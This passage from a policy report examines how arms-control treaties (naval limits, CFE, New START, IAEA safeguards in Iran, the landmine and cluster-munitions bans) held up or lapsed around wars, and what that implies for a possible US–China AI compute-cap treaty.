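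Japan also used its notice period to design the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 65,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty limit. Design work began in 1934, and a shipyard laid the keel in November 1937. Finke sees a similar weakness in an AI treaty with a fixed end date, since developers who expect it to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race.

Britain, France and the United States tried to preserve some naval limits. Their London treaty of March 1936 dropped ratios and limited only the size of ships and guns, and it required each country to tell the others what it planned to build. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose its plans, they raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Germany had accepted a separate limit of 35% of the British fleet in 1935, but Hitler repudiated it in April 1939. When war began that September, the parties at war used a wartime clause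 in the 1936 treaty to suspend their obligations.

Formally this was a suspension, but it became permanent. The 1936 treaty was due to expire at the end of 1942, and the 1941 conference it called for to negotiate a successor never met. No later agreement has limited the overall size of the major navies. The war is only part of the reason. By 1945 Japan had no fleet to limit and aircraft had made the battleship obsolete, so restoring the old ratios would have been pointless. A compute cap also relies on a single measure of strength, which a long war might make just as irrelevant.

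### Tanks and guns in Europe

The other parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in Paris in November 1990, continued to observe it after one party suspended its participation. The treaty limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters each between the Atlantic and the Urals, so that neither side would have enough equipment for a surprise attack. By the end of 1995 the 30 parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons, and they carried out over 4,000 on-site inspections.

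The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was designed to balance NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect. Former Pact members then began joining NATO. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version that replaced bloc ceilings with national ones, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia objected to American plans for bases in Romania and Bulgaria. In July 2007 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty, and it did so that December.

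Russia therefore stopped applying the limits eight months before it invaded Georgia and more than six years before it seized Crimea. This timing mostly rules out open war as the cause, although smaller conflicts contributed. Russian troops were in Georgia and Moldova because of fighting in the early 1990s, and the dispute over their presence blocked the one serious attempt to repair the treaty.

NATO members continued to observe the ceilings. They did not stop sending Russia their data until 2011. Russia left the treaty altogether on 7 November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend it. Nearly all the remaining parties have followed, including Ukraine in 2025.

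The NATO members had kept to a limit for sixteen years without the country it was mainly meant to restrain. This is weaker evidence that treaties can outlive a defector than it looks, because most of those governments were shrinking their armies anyway and the ceilings constrained them very little. They suspended the treaty once they had begun to rearm. Members of a compute cap would be under pressure from the first month, because almost every country with an AI industry wants more computing power. Since the NATO governments suspended the treaty rather than withdrawing, it still exists in law and could resume, though nobody expects that to happen soon.

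### New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons was New START, signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Each country could inspect the other's bases at short notice up to 18 times a year. They made 328 inspections between 2011 and 2020, and by early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

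The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the two governments were on poor terms but nowhere near war. By August 2022, when Washington wanted to restart them, Russia had invaded Ukraine and the West had imposed sanctions. Moscow refused, complaining that visa and flight restrictions would keep its own inspectors out of the United States, and the inspections never resumed. Even without the pandemic, the war would probably have ended them in 2022.

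Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported his argument that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were seeking its defeat. He also accused Western specialists of helping to prepare a Ukrainian drone attack in December 2022 on Engels, a base for Russia's nuclear bombers. Although the United States and Russia were not fighting each other, American arms for Ukraine and Ukraine's ability to strike the sites inspectors would visit were enough for Russia to suspend the treaty.

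Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and over the next few months it stopped sharing data and withdrew Russian inspectors' visas. Without inspections, the United States could no longer confirm Russia's warhead numbers. In early 2025 the State Department judged that Russia had stayed close to the limit during 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. That is a fairly good record for a treaty without inspections. Each country could still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and a large build-up takes years, so neither had much reason to fear a sudden change, whereas a secret AI training run could finish in a few months.

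New START expired on 5 February 2026. It would have expired then even without a war, because the treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents had used in 2021. Conflict affected the treaty's last years mainly by taking away the time to negotiate a replacement. American and Russian officials had begun talks in 2021 on what should follow the treaty, but the United States broke them off when Russia invaded Ukraine.

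### The search for a successor

In the autumn of 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did too and took no steps to upset the nuclear balance, such as building up its missile defences. Trump called the idea good but never formally replied, according to Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site. American and Russian negotiators discussed the question in Abu Dhabi as the treaty expired, and the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need to start talks quickly. Axios reported that the negotiators had considered an informal six-month extension of the limits, but Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that any extension would have to be formal.

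Officials met again in Geneva on 23 February, and the Americans scheduled a similar meeting with the Chinese for the next day. Washington wants a treaty that includes China, whose arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads. China refuses, saying its arsenal is still much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Russia wants any new deal to count British and French weapons. By August no dialogue was under way, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

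The Shenzhen summit in November promised "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the summit announced no arms control negotiations and that Putin conceded the declaration set no ambitious goals. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control treaties. In the group's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the five original nuclear powers have held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. As of December 2026, the United States was not negotiating a successor treaty with Russia or China.

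The war in Ukraine explains this less well than it did in 2022. Trump and Putin now meet while the war continues, and the main disagreement is over which countries a new treaty should cover. An AI agreement that lapsed during a US–China war might be hard to revive afterwards for the same reason. If other countries had caught up in AI by then, the US or China could insist on including them, which would rule out a return to the old two-party deal.

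Some practices survived. Under a separate 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia tell each other at least 24 hours before they test a long-range missile, including where it will be launched and where it should land. Both said in 2023 that they would continue to do so. In March 2022, days into the invasion, the American and Russian militaries opened a new telephone line to avoid accidental clashes. In November 2024, Russia fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro and warned Washington about half an hour beforehand so that nobody would mistake it for a nuclear attack. On the day New START expired, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue after a break of more than four years.

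These arrangements have lasted because both sides need them most when relations are worst, and because a launch notice reveals almost nothing an enemy could target. Fujimoto and Benz recommend this type of arrangement, known as a confidence-building measure, for military AI until the time is right for formal limits. It reduces risk by making each side's conduct easier to interpret, without limiting the weapons themselves. The US–China incident channel is another such measure. On this record, it is more likely to work during a war than any inspection scheme, provided it is running before the war starts.

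### What inspectors lost in Iran

The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that no material goes into weapons. It has inspected Iran's sites since 1974, but the arrangement was already in poor condition before Iranian sites were bombed. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 deal that had given inspectors extra powers in Iran. Iran withdrew those powers in February 2021, and the agency could no longer monitor the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors had also spent years asking about uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-country board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

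Inspectors kept account of Iran's enriched uranium, their central task, until the war began. Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). By the agency's yardstick, the stockpile would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June.

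| Date | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | The IAEA stops all verification on the ground, with Iran's agreement |
| End of June 2025 | The IAEA withdraws its last inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July 2025 | An Iranian law suspends cooperation |
| August 2025 | Inspections resume at the Bushehr nuclear power plant |
| 9 September 2025 | The IAEA and Iran agree in Cairo on steps back to full inspection |
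| By November 2025 | Inspectors have returned to many undamaged sites, but no bombed one |
| 20 November 2025 | The board demands an account of the uranium, and Iran declares the Cairo agreement over |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and verification stops |
| June and September 2026 | Inspectors visit Bushehr and nowhere else |

The war plainly caused the International Atomic Energy Agency to lose access to Iran's enriched uranium. The agency could no longer weigh the uranium after June 2025 and had to rely on satellite images. In February 2026, commercial satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency asked for access to find out why. Iran replied that the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks and did not let anyone in.

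The agency doesn't know exactly where one of the declared plants is. Iran had announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were about to make their first visit when the bombing started. Iran has since told them that the plant was attacked too, but they cannot check this claim.

Inspectors nearly regained access to Iran in the summer of 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Fighting resumed about three weeks after the signing. In September, the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China, which can both veto any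 Security Council action, voted against.

By late November the IAEA had not checked Iran's enriched uranium for almost a year and a half, though it aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the agency's board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iranian deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi had just ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Washington met Iran's conditions (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

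Iran's legal argument has changed. The law of July 2025 suspended cooperation, but in September 2026 Iran's ambassador in Vienna denied that it had suspended anything. Najafi's *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) claims that bombing made safe access to the plants "materially impossible". It relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers changed circumstances, and Article 61, which lets a state suspend a treaty while something indispensable to carrying it out is temporarily missing or destroyed. Grossi maintains that Iran's inspection agreement cannot be suspended in any circumstances.

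Najafi's argument has merit for the bombed plants, at least while the bombing continued, because the agency itself had withdrawn its staff for their safety. It is much weaker for the thirteen declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not hit, several of which inspectors visited between the two wars. Still, if a US–China war damaged some data centres and left others intact, either government could make the same argument.

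### Did the inspectors help the attackers?

Iran also accuses the agency of aiding the attack, partly because the board found Iran in breach one day before Israel struck. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, in the newsletter Savage Minds, reports that Tehran also claims Grossi passed sensitive information about Iran's facilities to the United States and Israel, and argues that anyone demanding inspections in wartime is looking for new targets. Grossi told reporters in October 2025 that he "vigorously" rejected the accusation, and that nobody could believe one of the agency's reports would set off a military attack (Massoud (2025), in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred from US-bombed sites*).

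One documented incident comes close to the charge. On 14 May 2025, a month before the war, two inspectors at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, kept some pages describing the plant's interior and took them to Vienna. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls this an oversight and says that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that the agency returned them on 26 May. Iran barred the two inspectors. American bombers hit Fordow less than a month after the agency returned the pages.

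No public evidence shows that those pages, or anything else from the inspectors, reached a military planner. The attackers hardly needed them, since American, British and French intelligence had exposed Fordow in 2009 and Israeli agents had stolen a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. But Iran cannot rule out that inspectors' information was passed on, and its suspicion has a precedent. In the 1990s American intelligence used a UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Inspection always exposes the inspected country to some extent. The bombs of June 2025 fell on the sites outsiders knew best, and Iran then had to ask whether a site was safer if outsiders had never seen it.

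The attacks also went against a decades-old resolution by the agency's member states, which held that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under attack while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites* (2026).

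### Inspecting a data centre during a war

If war broke out while inspectors were living at the largest American and Chinese data centres under a compute cap, the Iranian case suggests that they would leave before anyone expelled them. In both 2025 and 2026, the IAEA stopped work as soon as the attacks began, to protect its staff. A treaty that relies on on-site inspectors would therefore probably lose them on the first day of a war, even if both governments wanted to comply.

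A similar gap in inspections would do more harm to an AI agreement than to a nuclear one. If Iran's uranium turns up, inspectors can weigh it, measure its enrichment and work out most of what happened while they were away. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another site in hours and delete from the first. Chips can also run for months and leave little physical trace of what they computed. Algorithms would also improve while inspectors were away. The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues assumes a threefold improvement each year, which over eighteen months would cut the computing power needed for a given model by a factor of about five. A cap that made sense when the inspectors left would therefore be far too loose when they returned.

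Satellites would help even less than at Isfahan. They could show that a data centre was drawing power, but not what its chips were computing.

Neutral inspectors might not solve the problem. The IAEA's staff are international civil servants, so they are more neutral than a council of only the United States and China could be, but Iran still distrusted them, partly because they report to a board on which the United States sits. A treaty could let neutral inspectors keep their findings sealed until a ceasefire, but sealed findings would not reassure the other side during the war, when that side would be deciding whether to keep to the cap.

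Bushehr is the modest exception. Inspectors returned there after both attacks, even though strikes in 2026 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Russia built the power station and supplies its fuel, and the plant has little to do with making a bomb, so Iran gives away almost nothing by letting inspectors in. Some data centres might be similar, such as one that a neutral company runs for hospitals or banks, but inspection matters least at sites like these.

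The United States and China could have an option that Iran lacked. Iran was far weaker than its attackers and had no inspectors in American or Israeli plants, so it could not offer access in exchange for access. Two equal powers could each admit the other's inspectors for as long as the other did the same. However, New START had this arrangement between the United States and Russia, which were not fighting each other, and inspections still did not resume after they stopped.

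The return of inspectors would also have to be negotiated. Iran has made their return conditional on a permanent end to the war, and it wants the naval blockade lifted, reparations and the release of its frozen money before it will negotiate over its nuclear programme. By November 2026, the UN nuclear agency had reduced its request to "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. After a US–China war, the side that had gained most from unmonitored AI training would have a strong reason to let such negotiations drag on.

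## Landmine and cluster-bomb bans abandoned by states that fear invasion

Between 2024 and 2026, five European countries left treaties banning landmines or cluster bombs because of the threat from Russia. Ukraine, already at war with Russia, tried to suspend the landmine treaty. Governments had joined these bans mainly to protect civilians, whereas the naval treaties and New START were meant to balance rivals' arsenals. The exits are therefore the closest recent case of countries dropping an ethical limit because they feared for their survival. Landmines also resemble autonomous weapons in that no human decides whom they kill once a soldier has laid them.

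### What the treaties ban

The Ottawa treaty of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its members to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Members must also destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sets similar rules for bombs, rockets and shells that scatter many bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and then act like landmines.

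Civilians suffer most from landmines and cluster bombs, often years after a war. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and at least 84% of them were civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

Campaigners had good reasons to think the treaties had created a lasting stigma. Ninety-four members of the Ottawa treaty have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. No country had left a humanitarian disarmament treaty before Lithuania did, according to Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024).

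The stigma against landmines seemed to influence even some states outside the Ottawa treaty. The United States never joined, arguing that it needed mines to defend South Korea. But it stopped producing them, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to other countries until 2024 (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

### Six exits in two years

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention first, after a vote of 103 to 1 (Perminas, 2024, *Lithuania leaves convention banning cluster munitions*). It had never owned or used the weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails*. Defence minister Laurynas Kasčiūnas said it would be "very wrong" for a country preparing its defence to announce which weapons it would not use.

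In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. All five parliaments had voted to leave by the end of June.

| Country and treaty | Vote in parliament | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | 18 July 2024: 103–1 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
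| Latvia, landmines | 16 April 2025: 66–14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania, landmines | 8 May 2025: 107–0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia, landmines | 4 June 2025: 81 in favour | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland, landmines | 19 June 2025: 157–18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland, landmines | 25 June 2025 (lower house): 413–15 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

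Every vote to withdraw passed by a wide margin. In Lithuania, three members abstained and nobody opposed leaving the landmine treaty, according to Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025). In Latvia, all 14 votes against withdrawal came from two parties, For Stability and Latvia First, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

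The governments mostly said they wanted more military options. Ināra Mūrniece, who chaired the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee, said leaving the Ottawa Convention would give the army "room for manoeuvre", according to the Saeima's *Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, spoke of "greater flexibility and freedom to choose weapons systems", the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported. Estonia told the other members its exit was a "limited and proportionate response" to the threat from Russia.

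It is less clear that the mines would help much. Portal Obronny's Polish report *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* quotes Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, who complained that during Poland's withdrawal from the mine ban nobody had produced data showing that anti-personnel mines stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. Ploszka campaigns against the weapon, and armies may have evidence they do not publish. Still, the governments were willing to give up the ban without making a public case that the mines worked.

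None of the five countries that left the Ottawa treaty was at war, so they did not yet face what Walzer calls a supreme emergency, a threat so grave and so near that some believe it overrides the rules of war.

### The rule against leaving during a war

Under Article 20 of the Ottawa treaty, a withdrawal takes effect six months after the country gives notice. But if the country is in an armed conflict then, it stays bound until the conflict ends. If Russia had invaded Finland in the autumn of 2025 and still been fighting there on 10 January 2026, the Finnish army would have had to fight the whole war without anti-personnel mines.

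The rule keeps the ban in force when armies most want to break it. It also gives a government that fears invasion a strong reason to leave while it still can. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, warns in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that governments may refuse to join such treaties at all, for fear that a war will trap them in a ban their enemy has not accepted.

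An AI treaty with the same rule could make a crisis over Taiwan worse. The United States and China would each have reason to give notice of withdrawal before any fighting began, and each might see the other's notice as preparation for war.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine, a party to the Ottawa treaty since 2006, could not withdraw in the ordinary way because it was already at war. Russia never joined, and its forces have mined Ukraine so heavily that campaigners call it the most extensive use of mines in decades, according to Boursorama's French news report *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

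On 29 June 2025 the Ukrainian president signed a decree on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) notes that this made Ukraine the first country to refuse its obligations under the treaty during a war. The government settled on suspension instead. Babel reported that 299 members of parliament voted to suspend the treaty until Russia's aggression completely stopped. Ukraine then notified the UN that the suspension had begun on 17 July.

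Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Critics answered that members of the Ottawa treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, and that the treaty has no suspension clause. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* argues that the negotiators deliberately left out exceptions. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict.

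Kolb gives Ukraine's case more credit but still finds that Ukraine remains bound. One argument for Ukraine is that a country allowed to leave a treaty should also be allowed to suspend it, which is a milder step. But the suspension would have to follow the rules for leaving, so it could not begin until the war was over. Ukraine also cannot claim that Russia breached the treaty, because Russia is not a party.

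Ukraine's remaining argument is that circumstances have changed, but no international tribunal has accepted such an argument since the Vienna Convention came into force. Ukraine might say that it joined on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight without mines against an invader that used them, and that nobody foresaw such an invasion. Kolb thinks the legal test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. One reply is that governments wrote the ban on using mines with war in mind, so war can hardly be an unforeseen change. Even if the argument succeeded, Ukraine could not suspend the treaty immediately on its own, because it would first have had to consult the other members.

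Austria, Belgium, Colombia, Norway and Switzerland filed formal objections with the UN to Ukraine's suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, and several other governments sent messages about it. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The convention's *Final report* (2025) records an invitation to a "cooperative dialogue" but no penalty.

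The ruling had little visible effect on the war. Human Rights Watch reported that by November 2026 Ukraine had acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including types that drones drop. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) adds that some were 3D-printed. In a June statement, Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed to signs that Ukrainian forces had been using mines since 2024. If so, the army broke the ban before the government tried to suspend it. The United States had announced in late 2024 that it would send Ukraine mines that the treaty prohibits.

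### New mines, but no further exits

Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers. Production could start as early as the end of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Polish officials have talked of laying mines along Poland's borders and exporting them to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Lithuania has discussed production with Poland and Ukraine. An Estonian parliamentary committee introduced a bill to legalise landmine transfers, according to the Riigikogu's *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines*.

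The five countries that left do not appear to have laid any mines yet. Boursorama reports that campaigners believe the governments of Ukraine, Russia, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and possibly the United States used mines in the latest reporting period.

In a speech in November 2024, before any state had left the Ottawa treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told members there could be "no justification" for using antipersonnel mines. After the five states gave notice that they would withdraw, the ICRC and at least 22 member governments expressed deep concern, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "a dangerous race to the bottom" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, Addressing States Parties to Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, Urges Stronger Resolve*).

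The members' official response was milder. At their December 2025 meeting, they noted the exits "with regret" but also described them as an exercise of national sovereignty. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak, according to Abramson.

The race Guterres described had not started by early December 2026. Still only five countries had left the Ottawa treaty, and only Lithuania had left the cluster munitions convention. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the Ottawa treaty in 2025, the first new members since 2017. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, while fighting continued on its territory. It had stayed out for more than twenty years, citing its security situation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Vanuatu became the 112th member of the cluster munitions convention in March, according to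 the convention's *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM*.

Croatia's interior minister, Davor Božinović, told the latest meeting of the landmine treaty's members that Croatia supports the ban precisely because it has known war. He said that minefields had not determined the outcome of Croatia's 1995 offensives but had threatened civilians long afterwards, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Hrvatska nakon gotovo 30 godina završila razminiranje*.

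### Did the stigma collapse?

Most of the Ottawa treaty's 162 remaining members do not expect an invasion and have little use for mines, so they give up almost nothing by staying. NATO governments kept to their ceilings on tanks after 2007 for much the same reason. The treaty's large membership is therefore weak evidence that the ban survived the departure of a few frontline states.

Members that might want mines are a better test. Leaving aside Belarus, which is Russia's ally, seven members had a land border with Russia in 2024: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland and Ukraine. Six have given up the ban or tried to. Norway kept it and objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. Norway had less need of mines than the others because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic. It also had more pride in the ban because it hosted the negotiations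 that produced the treaty.

The seven cases are not independent, because the same invader alarmed all the governments involved, and the Baltic states and Poland planned their exits together. There is also some evidence against a complete collapse of the bans. The departing governments withdrew legally instead of cheating, and promised to keep obeying humanitarian law and supporting mine clearance. Cambodia and Thailand, both members of the mine ban, fought each other in 2025, and mines injured Thai soldiers near the border, but neither country left.

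Lebanon is the best counterexample because it accepted the ban during a war. But it had never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, so joining required a smaller change to its defence plans than staying in the treaty would have required of Finland or Poland. Whether the stigma held generally depended on whether governments thought they might need the weapon to survive.

### Bans without the leading military powers

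Russia, China and the United States never joined the Ottawa treaty. Finland and its neighbours therefore observed the treaty's limits without any matching restraint from Russia, whose army they feared.

American restraint is the best evidence that a ban can influence a power that stays outside it, but that restraint proved easy to reverse. Abramson reports that on 2 December 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the previous administration's limits in a memo that lets the US military deploy mines anywhere in the world. The United States faced no threat of invasion, so fear for national survival cannot explain the change. Because it had never joined the treaty, it did not have to give notice first.

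One or both of the leading powers have also not joined declarations on military AI, and the same might happen with a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 a UN conference gave government experts two years to develop an agreement on such weapons but did not require it to be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations.

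Those states could go ahead by themselves. When the same UN forum failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of governments took the talks elsewhere and wrote the Ottawa treaty without the major powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatize them in much of the world. But the countries doing most of the fighting in a US–China war would probably be outside it, and members near China, such as Japan or the Philippines, might face the same pressure to withdraw that Finland and Lithuania did.

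They could also rearm much faster. Finland will not begin making mines until about two years after its exit, because it has to set up production first. An army whose drones already had the necessary sensors and computers might need only a software update.

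## Statistical studies of treaties and wartime conduct

The withdrawals from the mine ban involve only one weapon and one feared invader. Political scientists have looked for broader patterns in data on a century of wars and an even longer list of treaties.

### A century of wars, pair by pair

James Morrow of the University of Michigan built one of the main datasets on compliance with the laws of war. He published its main results in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and later expanded them into a book, *Order within Anarchy*. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of the book, describes the method. Morrow split each war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 into pairs of enemies and scored how each side treated the other on nine subjects. For example, Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War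 is one case.

Each score combines how serious the violations were with how often they happened. Of the 947 cases with enough evidence to score, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none. A case could be rated "high" despite a few major violations.

The differences between subjects were large. The table, calculated from Morrow's figures, leaves out declarations of war, where one side cannot reciprocate.

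| Subject | Pairs of enemies | Neither side broke the rules | One side did | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 79 (77%) | 14 | 9 |
| Ceasefires and flags of truce | 34 | 13 (38%) | 6 | 15 |
| Bombing from the air | 80 | 20 (25%) | 33 | 27 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 12 (24%) | 22 | 16 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 6 (7%) | 17 | 62 |
| Enemy wounded | 59 | 2 (3%) | 17 | 40 |
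| Cultural property | 33 | 1 (3%) | 3 | 29 |
| Civilians | 90 | 2 (2%) | 9 | 79 |

The table probably exaggerates both ends of the ranking. Morrow assumed that nobody had used gas in a war if specialist histories did not mention it, and he treated every state as able to make it. Some of the 79 clean pairs may therefore have had no gas. For civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property, however, he assumed that a side had committed a few violations if he had no information about it, because he reasoned that even the best armies do.

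The order of the subjects is still believable, and Morrow explains it well. A soldier can't use gas unless commanders hand it out, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy cannot easily tell whether a violation was one soldier's crime or official policy, and the two armies start retaliating against each other.

By this reasoning, a compute cap is somewhat like the ban on gas, because a government can control its few largest data centres and junior officers cannot start training runs. A rule that a human must approve every strike is closer to the rules on prisoners, because thousands of drone operators could ignore it under fire and their commanders might never find out. However, central control does not guarantee compliance. Governments also control their bombers, and only a quarter of the pairs avoided violations in the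 air.

### What ratification changed

In Morrow's statistical model, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. The response to an enemy's violations was at least a quarter stronger than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more common. The model allowed for the treaty's subject, the intensity of the war, the balance of power and whether each state was a democracy. Without these adjustments, the difference in compliance was small. Full compliance occurred in 42% of cases when both enemies had ratified the treaty and 39% when at least one had not.

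A shared treaty seems to deter the first violation and also to make retaliation more likely if one occurs anyway. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days, according to the model.

Compliance was worst in pairs where only one side had ratified. These pairs averaged 4.23 on a combined scale from 2 (both comply fully) to 8 (neither complies at all), compared with 3.78 when both had ratified and 3.74 when neither had. The gap is modest, but it is a reason to doubt that an AI treaty would restrain a war between two rivals if only one of them had joined.

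The timing of violations gives little support to the idea that governments break the rules out of desperation. The risk of a first violation was highest at the start of a war and had fallen by more than half after a month. Morrow found only nine cases in which a rule held for at least a year before one side seriously broke it. The violator was clearly losing in just one of them, when retreating Serbian troops marched Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains in 1915. Governments that expected to gain from breaking a rule usually broke it early, often because the enemy could not respond in kind. In a short review titled *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner likewise concludes from the theory that a state may break a law that puts it at a disadvantage even if the enemy then breaks it too. A country that entered a war with a clear lead in military AI might make that calculation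 on the first day.

Morrow found no regular pattern of armies responding to a violation on one subject by breaking the rules on another, for example by killing civilians in revenge for mistreated prisoners. If states treated AI limits the same way, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons could survive the collapse of a compute cap.

The evidence for reciprocity is limited because Morrow gave each side one score per subject for a whole war, so the scores cannot show who was responding to whom. A savage war might make both armies behave badly without either one retaliating. Morrow used a standard statistical technique that can only partly correct for this problem. He also has the dates of many first violations, but he warns that a quick second violation was not necessarily a reprisal.

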